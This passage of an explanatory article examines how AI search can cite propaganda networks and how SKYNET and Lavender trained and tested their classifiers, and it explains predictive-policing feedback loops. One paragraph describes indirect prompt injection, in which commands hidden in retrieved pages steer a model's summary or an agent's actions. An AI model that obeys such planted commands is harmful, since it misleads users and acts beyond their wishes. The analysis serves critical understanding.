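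The known effect is small. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer. This shows that the pages could reach users, but not how often they did or whether they changed anyone's vote. VisionHeight did not say who was responsible for the sites, and Johnson's report does not connect them with Russia.

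The Ballot Brief, a separate website, better shows how often chatbots can cite a single publisher. One man built the election guide with AI to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of answers about the election and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first used voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The percentages measure how often the chatbots cited the site, not how much of its content was wrong.

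### Many pages, one source

Analysts who work with open-source intelligence commonly gain confidence when several outlets report the same thing. The rule depends on the outlets having learned it separately. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report from a typical source is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. With k independent sources, the odds become:

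(1/9) × 3ᵏ

Five independent reports raise the probability that the story is true from 10 percent to 96 percent, or odds of 27 to 1. If four of the five pages copied the fifth, k is only 1, and the probability is 25 percent. If the original publisher was equally likely to run the story whether or not it was true, its report multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 3, and the probability stays at 10 percent however many copies appear.

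The Pravda network can produce this false corroboration on a large scale, because the same article may appear on dozens of its sites in different languages. Miller and his co-authors call making one source look like many "synthetic laundering". Someone who opens five of the pages may notice that they share a sentence, a photograph or a misspelt name, but a language model's summary rewords the claim and may mention only that several outlets reported it. Asking a second chatbot is a weak check, since both may have retrieved the same pages. According to an article in Lawfare, a falsehood in a chatbot's answer is also almost impossible for outsiders to trace, because it leaves no public post that anyone can flag.

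The analyst therefore has to open the links, trace each page back to its earliest version and count origins instead of pages. The earliest version may still be false, so the analyst also has to check whether its author could have known what happened. Five websites and one satellite picture of the village are better evidence than fifty websites. An analyst who knows that a page came from the Pravda network can still use it as a record of what the network's operators wanted to spread.

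Blocking known propaganda sites would help with the Pravda network but would miss much else. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, had trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and mark those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A list of banned domains missed most of them, because mainstream sites also carried such material. The best language model they tried did better by reading the text itself. It scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the share of propaganda a system finds, R, with the share of its alarms that are correct, P:

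F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, the model would miss 27 percent of the propaganda, and 27 percent of the pages it flagged would be false alarms. Smaller models flagged too many pages because they classified pages about a narrative as endorsing it. A filter with that fault could hide the fact-checks an analyst most needs.

Retrieved pages can also carry instructions to the model, sometimes in text that a human visitor can't see. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved page as one stream of text, so it may follow a command in the page instead of assessing it. Such a command could make a summary leave out a rival source, and if the command is hidden, an analyst who opened the page in a browser would see nothing wrong. The danger is greater if the model is an agent, because the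 page's author may be able to make it send messages or change files.

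## SKYNET: searching 55 million phones with seven known couriers

In about 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers as part of a program called SKYNET. The doubts about that search concern the agency's own choices: which phones it used as examples, which it assumed were innocent and how it tested the result. No public evidence suggests that anyone planted false material in the records. The Intercept (2015) published two presentations about the program that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The more useful one, *SKYNET* (2012), is a set of 20 slides dated 5 June 2012 in which NSA researchers describe a machine-learning experiment.

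Couriers carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, so a courier could lead the agency to people it could not otherwise find. According to The Intercept, the CIA located Osama bin Laden after tracking a courier through his calling patterns.

### Travel and calling habits

The NSA obtained call metadata in bulk from major Pakistani telephone companies. The metadata included who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what anyone said. The researchers scanned about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. They looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than following chains of calls outward from known suspects.

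A selector identifies a phone, not the person using it. Yee (2024), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, quotes a whistleblower from the American drone program on how often analysts linked a phone to the wrong man, sometimes learning months later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time".

The researchers calculated 80 features for each phone, including the average number of incoming voice calls a day and the number of cell towers it had used. The tower counts showed that the known couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The second presentation, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists the habits that the wider program looked for, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back, overnight stays, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, switching the phone off,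 and receiving calls without making any.

Some of these habits are ways of avoiding surveillance. A program that counts SIM card changes is more likely to flag a courier who swaps cards to hide, but also a student who keeps two cards for cheaper calls. A courier who leaves his phone at home doesn't appear in the records.

### How a random forest scores a phone

The researchers' best results came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. In one tree, the first question might be whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a week and the next whether it made fewer than two calls a day, with the answers leading to a label of "courier" or "not courier". An algorithm picks the questions and cut-off numbers that best separate the labelled examples. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples, so the algorithm builds many,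 each from a different random sample of the phones and with a random choice of features available at each question.

A phone's score is usually the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. If 240 of 300 trees do, the score is 0.8. This means that the phone resembles the courier examples more than the others on the tests these trees happen to use. Like the vehicle counter's confidence score, the score isn't the probability that the classification is right. The researchers could rank all 55 million phones by score or choose a cut-off and flag every phone above it.

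The slides compare the forest with a simpler method that averaged the known couriers' features and scored each phone by its distance from that average. They report the false alarm rate, the share of innocent people wrongly flagged, at a cut-off that missed half of the couriers.

| Examples of couriers | Method and features | False alarm rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
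|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random ranking | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 |
| Known couriers | Distance from average, all | 20% | 1/18,000 | – |
| Known couriers | Distance from average, outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | – |
| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | Random forest, outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

The improvement from 20 percent to 0.18 percent is very large, but according to the slides' own heading, the algorithms can find couriers at such low rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

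### Six examples to learn from and one to find

The researchers had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. They removed one pair, trained the random forest to distinguish the other six from 100,000 randomly drawn phones, and checked how highly it scored the removed pair. They repeated this for each pair. This procedure, called leave-one-out cross-validation, is a sensible way to use scarce examples because the forest is always tested on a courier left out of its training.

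But it still leaves only seven examples, so each missed courier adds about 14 percentage points to the miss rate. If a method finds four of the seven, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18 to 90 percent, and even that range assumes the seven are a random sample.

The mean reciprocal rank is similarly fragile. It is the average of 1 divided by the position at which each held-out courier appeared. A value of 1/9.9 looks as if the couriers typically came tenth. But if one came second, another fifth, two about 150th and the other three far below, the average would be almost the same:

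(1/2 + 1/5 + 1/150 + 1/150) / 7 ≈ 0.10

A small number of examples also makes coincidences look like patterns. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, argue that counter-terrorism data have too few known cases and too many features, which makes a model more likely to learn meaningless correlations. Suppose each of the 80 features were a coin toss unrelated to whether someone is a courier. The chance that all six training couriers share the same value for a given feature is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or one in 32, so on average two or three of the 80 features would seem to describe every courier. With 60 couriers, this would practically never happen. Testing on the seventh courier offers some protection, because he probably won't share all the accidental traits, but seven couriers allow only seven such tests.

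The forest also could learn only about the kind of courier the NSA already knew. Researchers who study learning from a few known positives and many unlabelled cases often assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. *PUe* (2026) notes that the sample is often biased. If the seven came to the agency's attention because they travelled often and were careless with their phones, the forest would learn to find careless frequent travellers. The test couldn't reveal this bias, because the held-out courier was one of the same seven.

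### A hundred thousand phones assumed innocent

The researchers had no list of people confirmed not to be couriers, so they assumed that nobody in the random sample was one. This was nearly true. As an illustration, if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two of them.

Two mislabelled phones hardly affect a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, or 180 phones in 100,000. They matter more at 0.008 percent, or eight phones, one of which might be a real courier. They can also affect what the forest learns, since it trained on only six correctly labelled couriers. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes the general problem: treating every unlabelled case as negative penalises a model for recognising the positives among them. Testing is also difficult without confirmed negatives. *Accessible, Realistic, and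 Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) objects that many methods in this field rely on them to choose the best model, when in practice there are none.

The choice of comparison group made a bigger difference. In early trials the simpler method had an equal error rate, where misses and false alarms are equally common, of 10 to 20 percent. It did "much worse" once the researchers compared couriers only with phones that had been in Pakistan, had not left the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. A phone that is in London for half the year is easy to tell from a courier's, so removing such phones made the test harder and fairer. The 0.18 percent result came after that change. But most people in a random sample of Pakistanis don't travel much, so they are also fairly easy to tell from couriers.

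### Reports containing the word "courier"

To get more examples, the researchers searched the agency's reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in them. They discarded landlines and kept mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these phones to the training data, the false alarm rate fell from 0.18 to 0.008 percent.

A report that contains the word "courier" may also contain the number of a courier's brother, or of someone an analyst suspected and later cleared. The slides don't mention any check that each phone actually belonged to a courier. The travel filter probably removed some irrelevant numbers, but it also made the method partly circular, because the researchers chose examples whose travel looked suspicious and then trained a model to recognise suspicious travel. A courier whose travel looked ordinary couldn't get into the new examples.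 Verhelst and colleagues warn of a similar effect if agencies enlarge their training data with names from terrorist watch lists, which contain many people wrongly listed. The model would learn from those errors and flag more people who resemble the ones wrongly listed.

It is unclear whether the 0.008 percent comes from a test on only the original seven couriers or on the added phones as well. If the test included the added phones, the fall may partly reflect how easy they were to find. If it included only the seven couriers, the improvement was uneven, because the mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse, which would mean that couriers in the middle of the ranking rose while some near the top slipped.

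### How many flagged phones would be right

A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent on 55 million phones gives 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008 percent gives 4,400. The lower rate is based on about eight false alarms in a test of 100,000 phones, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 1,900 and 8,700.

The share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the property being searched for. If b is the base rate, s the share of couriers the model finds and f the false alarm rate, then:

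share of flagged phones that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The slides give s as one half and f as 0.18 or 0.008 percent. They contain no estimate of b, and nobody outside the agency can make one. With the assumed 1,000 couriers, the model would find 500. At the higher false alarm rate, 500 of the 99,500 flagged phones would belong to couriers, or 0.5 percent. At the lower rate, 500 of 4,900 would, or about 10 percent.

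| Assumed number of couriers | Flagged phones that are right, at 0.18% | Flagged phones that are right, at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

People who hear "0.008 percent false alarms" commonly conclude that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty, which is the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that European judges and legislators struggle to account for this fallacy when they rule on air passenger screening, where the people being searched for are also extremely rare.

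With 1,000 couriers in the pool, a flagged phone would be more likely than not to belong to a courier only if the false alarm rate were below 0.0009 percent, or one phone in 110,000. A test on 100,000 phones is too small to establish a rate that low. The researchers would have needed several times as many phones, and someone to check whether the last few apparent false alarms were really false.

### Why a journalist scored so high

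One slide shows the phone with the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide attributes it to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, with the label "PROB", presumably meaning probably. Zaidan has been media adviser to Syria's transitional president since August 2025, according to Jordan Daily. Retellings often leave out the two-city condition, but the slide doesn't establish that Zaidan's phone ranked first among all 55 million.

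The slide lists Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. He "absolutely" denied both memberships. The presentation contains no evidence for them, and the NSA declined to explain the label. Zaidan already had a terrorist watch list number, so The Intercept concluded that the government had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone.

Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden more than once and had received recordings from him for broadcast. In December 2011, six months before the date on the slides, he released a documentary about bin Laden's years in Pakistan, with interviews of Taliban fighters, officials and journalists. Such reporting requires repeated trips to the same cities and calls to people close to militants. The Intercept later quoted him describing journalists as "some sort of go-between" for parties that don't talk to each other, a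 description that also fits couriers. The metadata could show that his phone went to Peshawar, but not whether he was there to interview someone or deliver orders.

A random forest can learn to separate reporters from couriers only if its training examples include reporters labelled innocent. If we also assume that 200 journalists in Pakistan regularly met militants, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include 0.36 of theirs on average, and there would be about a 70 percent chance that it included none. The researchers could have deliberately added the phones of reporters, lorry drivers and travelling salesmen. That would have made the comparison harder and the scores more useful, but it would also have given couriers a reason to pose as journalists.

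The result can still be called a limited success, because the researchers asked which phones behaved like couriers' phones, and Zaidan's probably did. It would be an error to conclude from this that he was a courier or a member of al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had interviewed bin Laden, pointed out that by that standard any reporter who had spent time with the group would be a suspect. In *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015), the Committee to Protect Journalists warned that treating ordinary reporting as evidence of terrorism could discourage such reporting.

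Zaidan's place on the watch list and his high score also aren't independent evidence. If his contacts with militants put him on the list and shaped the travel and calls behind his score, both result from his work as a journalist, much as fifty websites can repeat one article.

### Patrick Ball's objection to the test

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published Patrick Ball's critique of the slides. Ball is a statistician and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that he thought there were too few known cases to train and test a model. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit". In a fuller quotation in ZME Science, he explained that testers usually hold some data back, and that the result is "ridiculously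 optimistic" if they don't.

Ball's charge holds only if the researchers tested the model on the same data they used to train it. For the couriers they did not, because they held out each one in turn. Nextgov's suggestion that they had not tested the model on new data is therefore too strong. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes the procedure correctly. Ball's more measured criticism, which he gave to SC Magazine, is much harder to answer. He said that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

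The researchers trained the forest to distinguish couriers from 100,000 random phones, and the results table refers to "100k test selectors". These may have been the same phones. If so, the forest had been trained with each one labelled innocent and would tend to give it a low score. The false alarm rate on the other 54.9 million phones would then be higher, perhaps much higher. Scoring each phone only with trees that were not trained on it avoids this problem, but it is unclear whether the researchers did so.

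The couriers may also have been too alike. The slides refer to seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards, which most accounts treat as seven people. If one man used two of the phones, or two men travelled together, holding out one phone for testing would leave a near copy in the training data. *Refnd* (2026) measured the effect of such similarity in models that predict how strongly peptides, short chains of amino acids, act against microbes. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the true values for test peptides that closely resembled one in the training data, and 0.50 for those that did not. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a paper on programs that identify drones by their radio signals, makes the related point that a test's reliability depends on the number of independent recordings, not the number of pieces cut from them. For SKYNET, the equivalent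 would be the number of unconnected couriers, which could have been three or four.

The researchers also tried several methods and sets of features on the same seven couriers and highlighted the combination that did best. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses the term "test-set erosion" for a test set's gradual loss of independence when its scores guide such choices. This selection probably made the exact rate look better, but the gap between 20 and 0.18 percent is too wide for selection to explain most of it.

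The outside check is also weaker than it appears. The researchers were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance, when a random list would have contained 0.64 on average. But the agency tasked phones for many reasons, and the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The count had been five before the researchers added the phones from the courier reports to the training data. Some of those phones may themselves have been tasked, and a forest would give high scores to its own training examples. Unless the researchers removed them from the ranking, part of the rise from five to 21 may only reflect phones the forest had been trained on.

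### Leads for analysts or targets for drones

Defenders of the program answer that the critics judged an experiment as if it were a finished system. The slides call the results preliminary and conclude that much remains to be done. Popular Science acknowledged that the NSA might have since refined or abandoned the method.

They also argue that the scores were meant to produce leads. The second presentation lists courier models as one tool among many and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. A list that is 90 percent wrong can still be useful as a source of leads. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, a phone picked at random has a one in 55,000 chance of being a courier's. A phone flagged at the lower false alarm rate has about a one in ten chance, which is more than 5,000 times higher. If an analyst needed two hours to check each phone, checking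 the 4,900 flagged phones would take six people about a year. At the higher false alarm rate it would take nearly 120 people the same time, so the dispute over how the researchers measured that rate matters in practice even if nobody treats a score as proof.

No public evidence connects SKYNET's output to a particular strike. Yee states that the United States used SKYNET for drone strikes in Pakistan, but relies on another scholar's work, and the slides describe no strike. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which shows that metadata mattered to targeting but not that this model did. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it much more likely that programs of this kind were one of several sources for human decisions. James Treinen, a security executive, told SC Magazine much the same,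 but qualified it with "or at least I would hope so".

Zaidan later sued the American government, believing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government could kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation in 2018, noting that he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had targeted. The judge assessed only Zaidan's allegations and did not determine how the agency had used its scores.

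A lead can also cause harm without ever reaching a drone operator. The second presentation tells analysts to look for a suspect's regular meeting places, find the other phones present at the same times, look for common contacts, and then "repeat procedure with resulting selectors". This may uncover a courier's network, but if the first phone belongs to a reporter, the next phones on the list may belong to the reporter's sources.

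## Lavender: how the definition of a militant became a label

The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. The Israeli military had longer lists when it searched Gaza for militants, but it had to decide who belonged on them. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so its employees included police officers, ministry clerks and rescue workers.

Most of what is public about that decision comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began with the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects much of their account.

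### Scores for almost everyone in Gaza

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after someone had assembled evidence against each one. In October 2023 it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, regardless of rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army didn't know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

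The army used a program called Lavender to find them. According to the officers, whose account also appears in the AI Incident Database, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for those characteristics in everyone else. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. B. said the program produced 37,000 names at its peak.

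One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its examples of militants included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said the team "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely". He argued that this also endangered people outside those jobs, because Lavender would look for similar patterns of communication in the general population. For example, a rescue worker may take calls from strangers at all hours and travel to places that have just been bombed, but so may an ambulance driver or an electrician whom nobody had labelled a militant.

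The definition also changed during the war. B. said the number of targets "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army let them act on Lavender's output without examining the evidence behind it. B. described spending 20 seconds on each junior target to check that he was male. Two sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

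The accounts don't fully agree on timing. An officer called E. said the army stopped bombing junior militants in large numbers after a week or two. By the others' account, the army had barely approved the lists for general use by then. Another source said it took a few more weeks before everyone Lavender had marked was in the system that tracked targets to their homes.

### The Israeli military's account

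In a statement to the Guardian, which had also reported the allegations, the Israeli military (IDF) said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. Commanders must also weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. The IDF denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

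According to the statement, an army may lawfully target two kinds of people: members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker is neither, unless he also fights. If such workers were labelled as militants in the training data, the labels did not follow the IDF's own standard.

Part of the dispute may arise because officers can skip a check that a directive requires. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, "Colonel Yoav", headed the data science and AI center of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham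 presents this system as a machine like Lavender, so it may or may not have been Lavender itself. Four days after Abraham's article appeared, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, UPI (2024) reported.

### What later reporting added

The most substantial later account is *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), published that December in The Washington Post. Three people familiar with the systems told the newspaper that Lavender dated from 2020 and scored people on their likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a score, as could appearing in Hamas files or frequently changing address or phone number. Such changes probably became much weaker evidence once the war began, because almost everyone in Gaza had to leave home and many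 people lost or exchanged phones.

The newspaper's sources described more checking than Abraham's did. They said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut the requirement to one at the start of the war. Vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

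This is good evidence that Lavender scored people and that some units rushed their checks. But the claim that civil defence workers were among the training examples rests on one anonymous source, and the IDF has not published the labels. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

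A documentary released in September 2026 adds testimony from 24 soldiers, according to its directors (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*). The film does not independently confirm Abraham's articles, because he had already used some of the interviews in them. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that selected targets using data from thousands of hacked phones. The IDF did not immediately respond to Balmer's request for comment.

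### How the army arrived at 10 percent

Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged before the army approved general use of its lists. The staff judged Lavender 90 percent accurate at identifying "affiliation with Hamas", which is where the reported 10 percent error rate comes from.

The sample was large enough for that purpose. If 270 of 300 people were correctly identified, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 93 percent. But the 10 percent is the share of flagged people who were misidentified, not a false alarm rate like SKYNET's. It also doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

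Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar, infers from this figure in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700. But the figure applies only to the threshold in use during the check, so if officers reached 37,000 by lowering the threshold afterward, the share of errors was probably higher.

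A more serious problem is the word "affiliation". Abraham elsewhere describes the wrongly flagged 10 percent as people outside Hamas's armed wing, but a ministry clerk can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its armed wing. If the checkers accepted clerks as correct, and if every fighter also counted as affiliated, then:

share of flagged people who were fighters = share affiliated × share of those affiliated who were fighters

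If the first share is 90 percent and the second is 50 percent, only 45 percent of the flagged people would have been fighters. The 50 percent is an illustration, because no public source gives the second share.

### The same 1,000 people under two definitions

Engineers usually train and test a model, like the vehicle counter, on labels that people made under the same instructions. If those instructions define rescue workers as militants, flagging a rescue worker counts as correct in both training and testing. A larger test measures more precisely how well the model follows the instructions, but it can't show that the instructions are wrong.

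Imagine a town of 1,000 adults. Fifty belong to an armed group, 150 have civilian jobs with the organisation that runs it, and 800 have no connection with either. A narrow definition of "militant" covers only the 50 fighters. A broad one also covers the 150 civilian employees. Engineers train one model on each set of labels, with these invented results:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
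|---|---|---|
| People labelled "militant" | 50 | 200 |
| People flagged | 50 | 200 |
| Fighters among them | 45 | 45 |
| Civilian employees among them | 4 | 135 |
| Unconnected people among them | 1 | 20 |
| Flags correct under the model's own definition | 90% | 90% |
| All 1,000 people classified correctly under that definition | 99% | 96% |
| Flags that point to a fighter | 90% | 22.5% |

An officer could truthfully tell a commander that 90 percent of either model's flags were correct, even though nine in ten of the narrow model's flags would point to a fighter, compared with fewer than one in four of the broad model's.

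The model's score also depends on which definition inspectors use in the test. If they checked the narrow model's flags against the broad definition, the flags on the four civilian employees would count as correct, and the score would rise from 90 to 98 percent even though the model had not improved.

Lowering a model's threshold can put as many civilians on a list as widening the definition of a militant, but a test can detect the errors that a lower threshold adds. If officers lowered the narrow model's threshold until it flagged 200 people, at most 50 could be fighters, so no more than 25 percent of the flags could be correct under the narrow definition. If they widened the definition instead, they could flag the same 200 people and still report that 90 percent of the flags were correct.

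### Mistakes and disagreements among labellers

Labellers also make mistakes when the definition is sound. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. An algorithm picked out examples whose labels differed from a trained model's confident predictions. Online workers reviewed these examples and confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across the ten sets, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

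This method can find a cat labelled "dog" because thousands of other cats have the right label. It would probably miss errors that follow a consistent rule. If every rescue worker in an archive is labelled "militant", a model trained on that archive will learn to predict the same label, and the algorithm will have no contradiction to detect.

Even specialists can disagree about what a satellite image shows. Zhu and colleagues (2020) had 15 experts label small satellite images by type of built-up or natural land for a dataset called So2Sat LCZ42. The work took six months, and when experts reviewed the labels, their overall confidence was 85 percent. In *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022), Koller, Kauermann and Zhu used the experts' separate votes to train models. If seven of ten experts choose one category and three choose another, the label becomes 0.7 for the first and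 0.3 for the second instead of a single answer. Models trained this way did better on new images and gave more reliable probabilities.

Instructions can greatly reduce disagreement. Röttger and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked three groups to decide whether Twitter posts were hateful. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

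κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. People who used their own judgment reached 0.20, while people with detailed written guidelines reached 0.78. A third group with only a short definition agreed about as little as the first.

The correction is important when the category is rare. If two analysts each label 10 percent of people as militants at random, they will agree on 82 percent of cases. Observed agreement of 90 percent would therefore give a kappa of only 0.44. A high kappa is evidence that people applied the same rule, but the rule may still be a bad one.

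### Remedies and their costs

Using several labellers per item reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each labeller is right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right 94 percent of the time, and a majority of five 97 percent. At half an hour per file for each labeller, 1,000 files take 500 hours of work with one labeller, 1,500 with three and 2,500 with five. The extra labellers don't help if all of them follow an instruction to count rescue workers as militants.

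Recording disagreement takes little storage, but someone must later decide what to do with a person whom two analysts called a militant and one did not. A service can also record "fighter", "police officer", "civil defence worker" and "clerk" separately instead of merging them into "operative". In the imaginary town, this would show that 135 of the 200 people the broad model flagged were civilian employees. However, labelling would be slower, similar categories would be confused more often, and each category would have fewer examples.

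A written definition has to settle borderline cases in advance. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helped Hamas without pay counted as an operative, and whether someone who had left the organisation still did. Answering such questions takes time from lawyers and people who know the society. Each change to the definition also requires relabelling the data and testing again, or officers will apply the old accuracy figure to the new definition.

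Expert reviewers can expose a bad definition if they judge whether a flagged person is a fighter, rather than whether the person meets the labelling instructions. Checking a few files is enough to find a large error of this kind. In the imaginary town, the chance that ten randomly chosen flags from the broad model would include no civilian employee is about one in 125,000. But qualified reviewers are hard to find. The Washington Post reported that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists while expanding its engineering staff, and that an internal audit had found some of the unit's Arabic-language tools failed to interpret important slang.

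### Loose definitions without a machine

People can apply equally loose definitions without a learning system. The gunship crews over Laos, for example, counted a truck as destroyed when a shell hit it. In Gaza, the army, not Lavender, decided to target every member of the armed wing. B. also said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Removing Lavender would not necessarily have narrowed the definition or made the checks more careful.

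The objection is right about where the error begins, but a model can spread it much further. About 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target center early in the war, according to the Post. On their own, they would probably have defined a militant in different ways, and their disagreements might have alerted a commander that the term was unclear. A model applies the same learned pattern to 2.3 million people. Senior Israeli commanders were also not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, the newspaper reported, so they had little reason to ask whose definition it was based on.

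A model is much easier to correct than 300 analysts' private ideas of what a militant is, provided that its developers keep the training labels and record each person's job. An inspector can then count the rescue workers among the examples, remove them and retrain the model.

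## Predictive policing: finding crime where police already look

Police records can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because they depend on where officers went as well as where crime happened. Place-based predictive policing programs use past records to forecast where crime will occur, and departments send extra patrols to those places. If officers find more crime there simply because more of them are present, the forecast appears to have come true, and the new records lead the program to pick the same places again.

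How far this happens depends on how police learn about a crime. Victims report burglaries and stolen cars whether or not an officer is nearby, but officers usually have to discover drug possession themselves. Reports are incomplete too, since people who distrust the police call them less often. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) concluded that software trained on police records "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

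### Drug crime in Oakland

To measure this bias, researchers need to know where crimes happened, whether or not the police noticed them. This is unknown for most crimes, but Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a large American health survey asks people about their drug use. They created a synthetic population of Oakland, California, made up of simulated residents with the same demographic mix as the real ones, and used the 2011 survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

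Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but in 2010 the areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Both had largely non-white, low-income populations.

The researchers then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. It derives from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. The forecast rate of crime in a square on day t is:

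λ(t) = μ + the sum, over earlier recorded crimes, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

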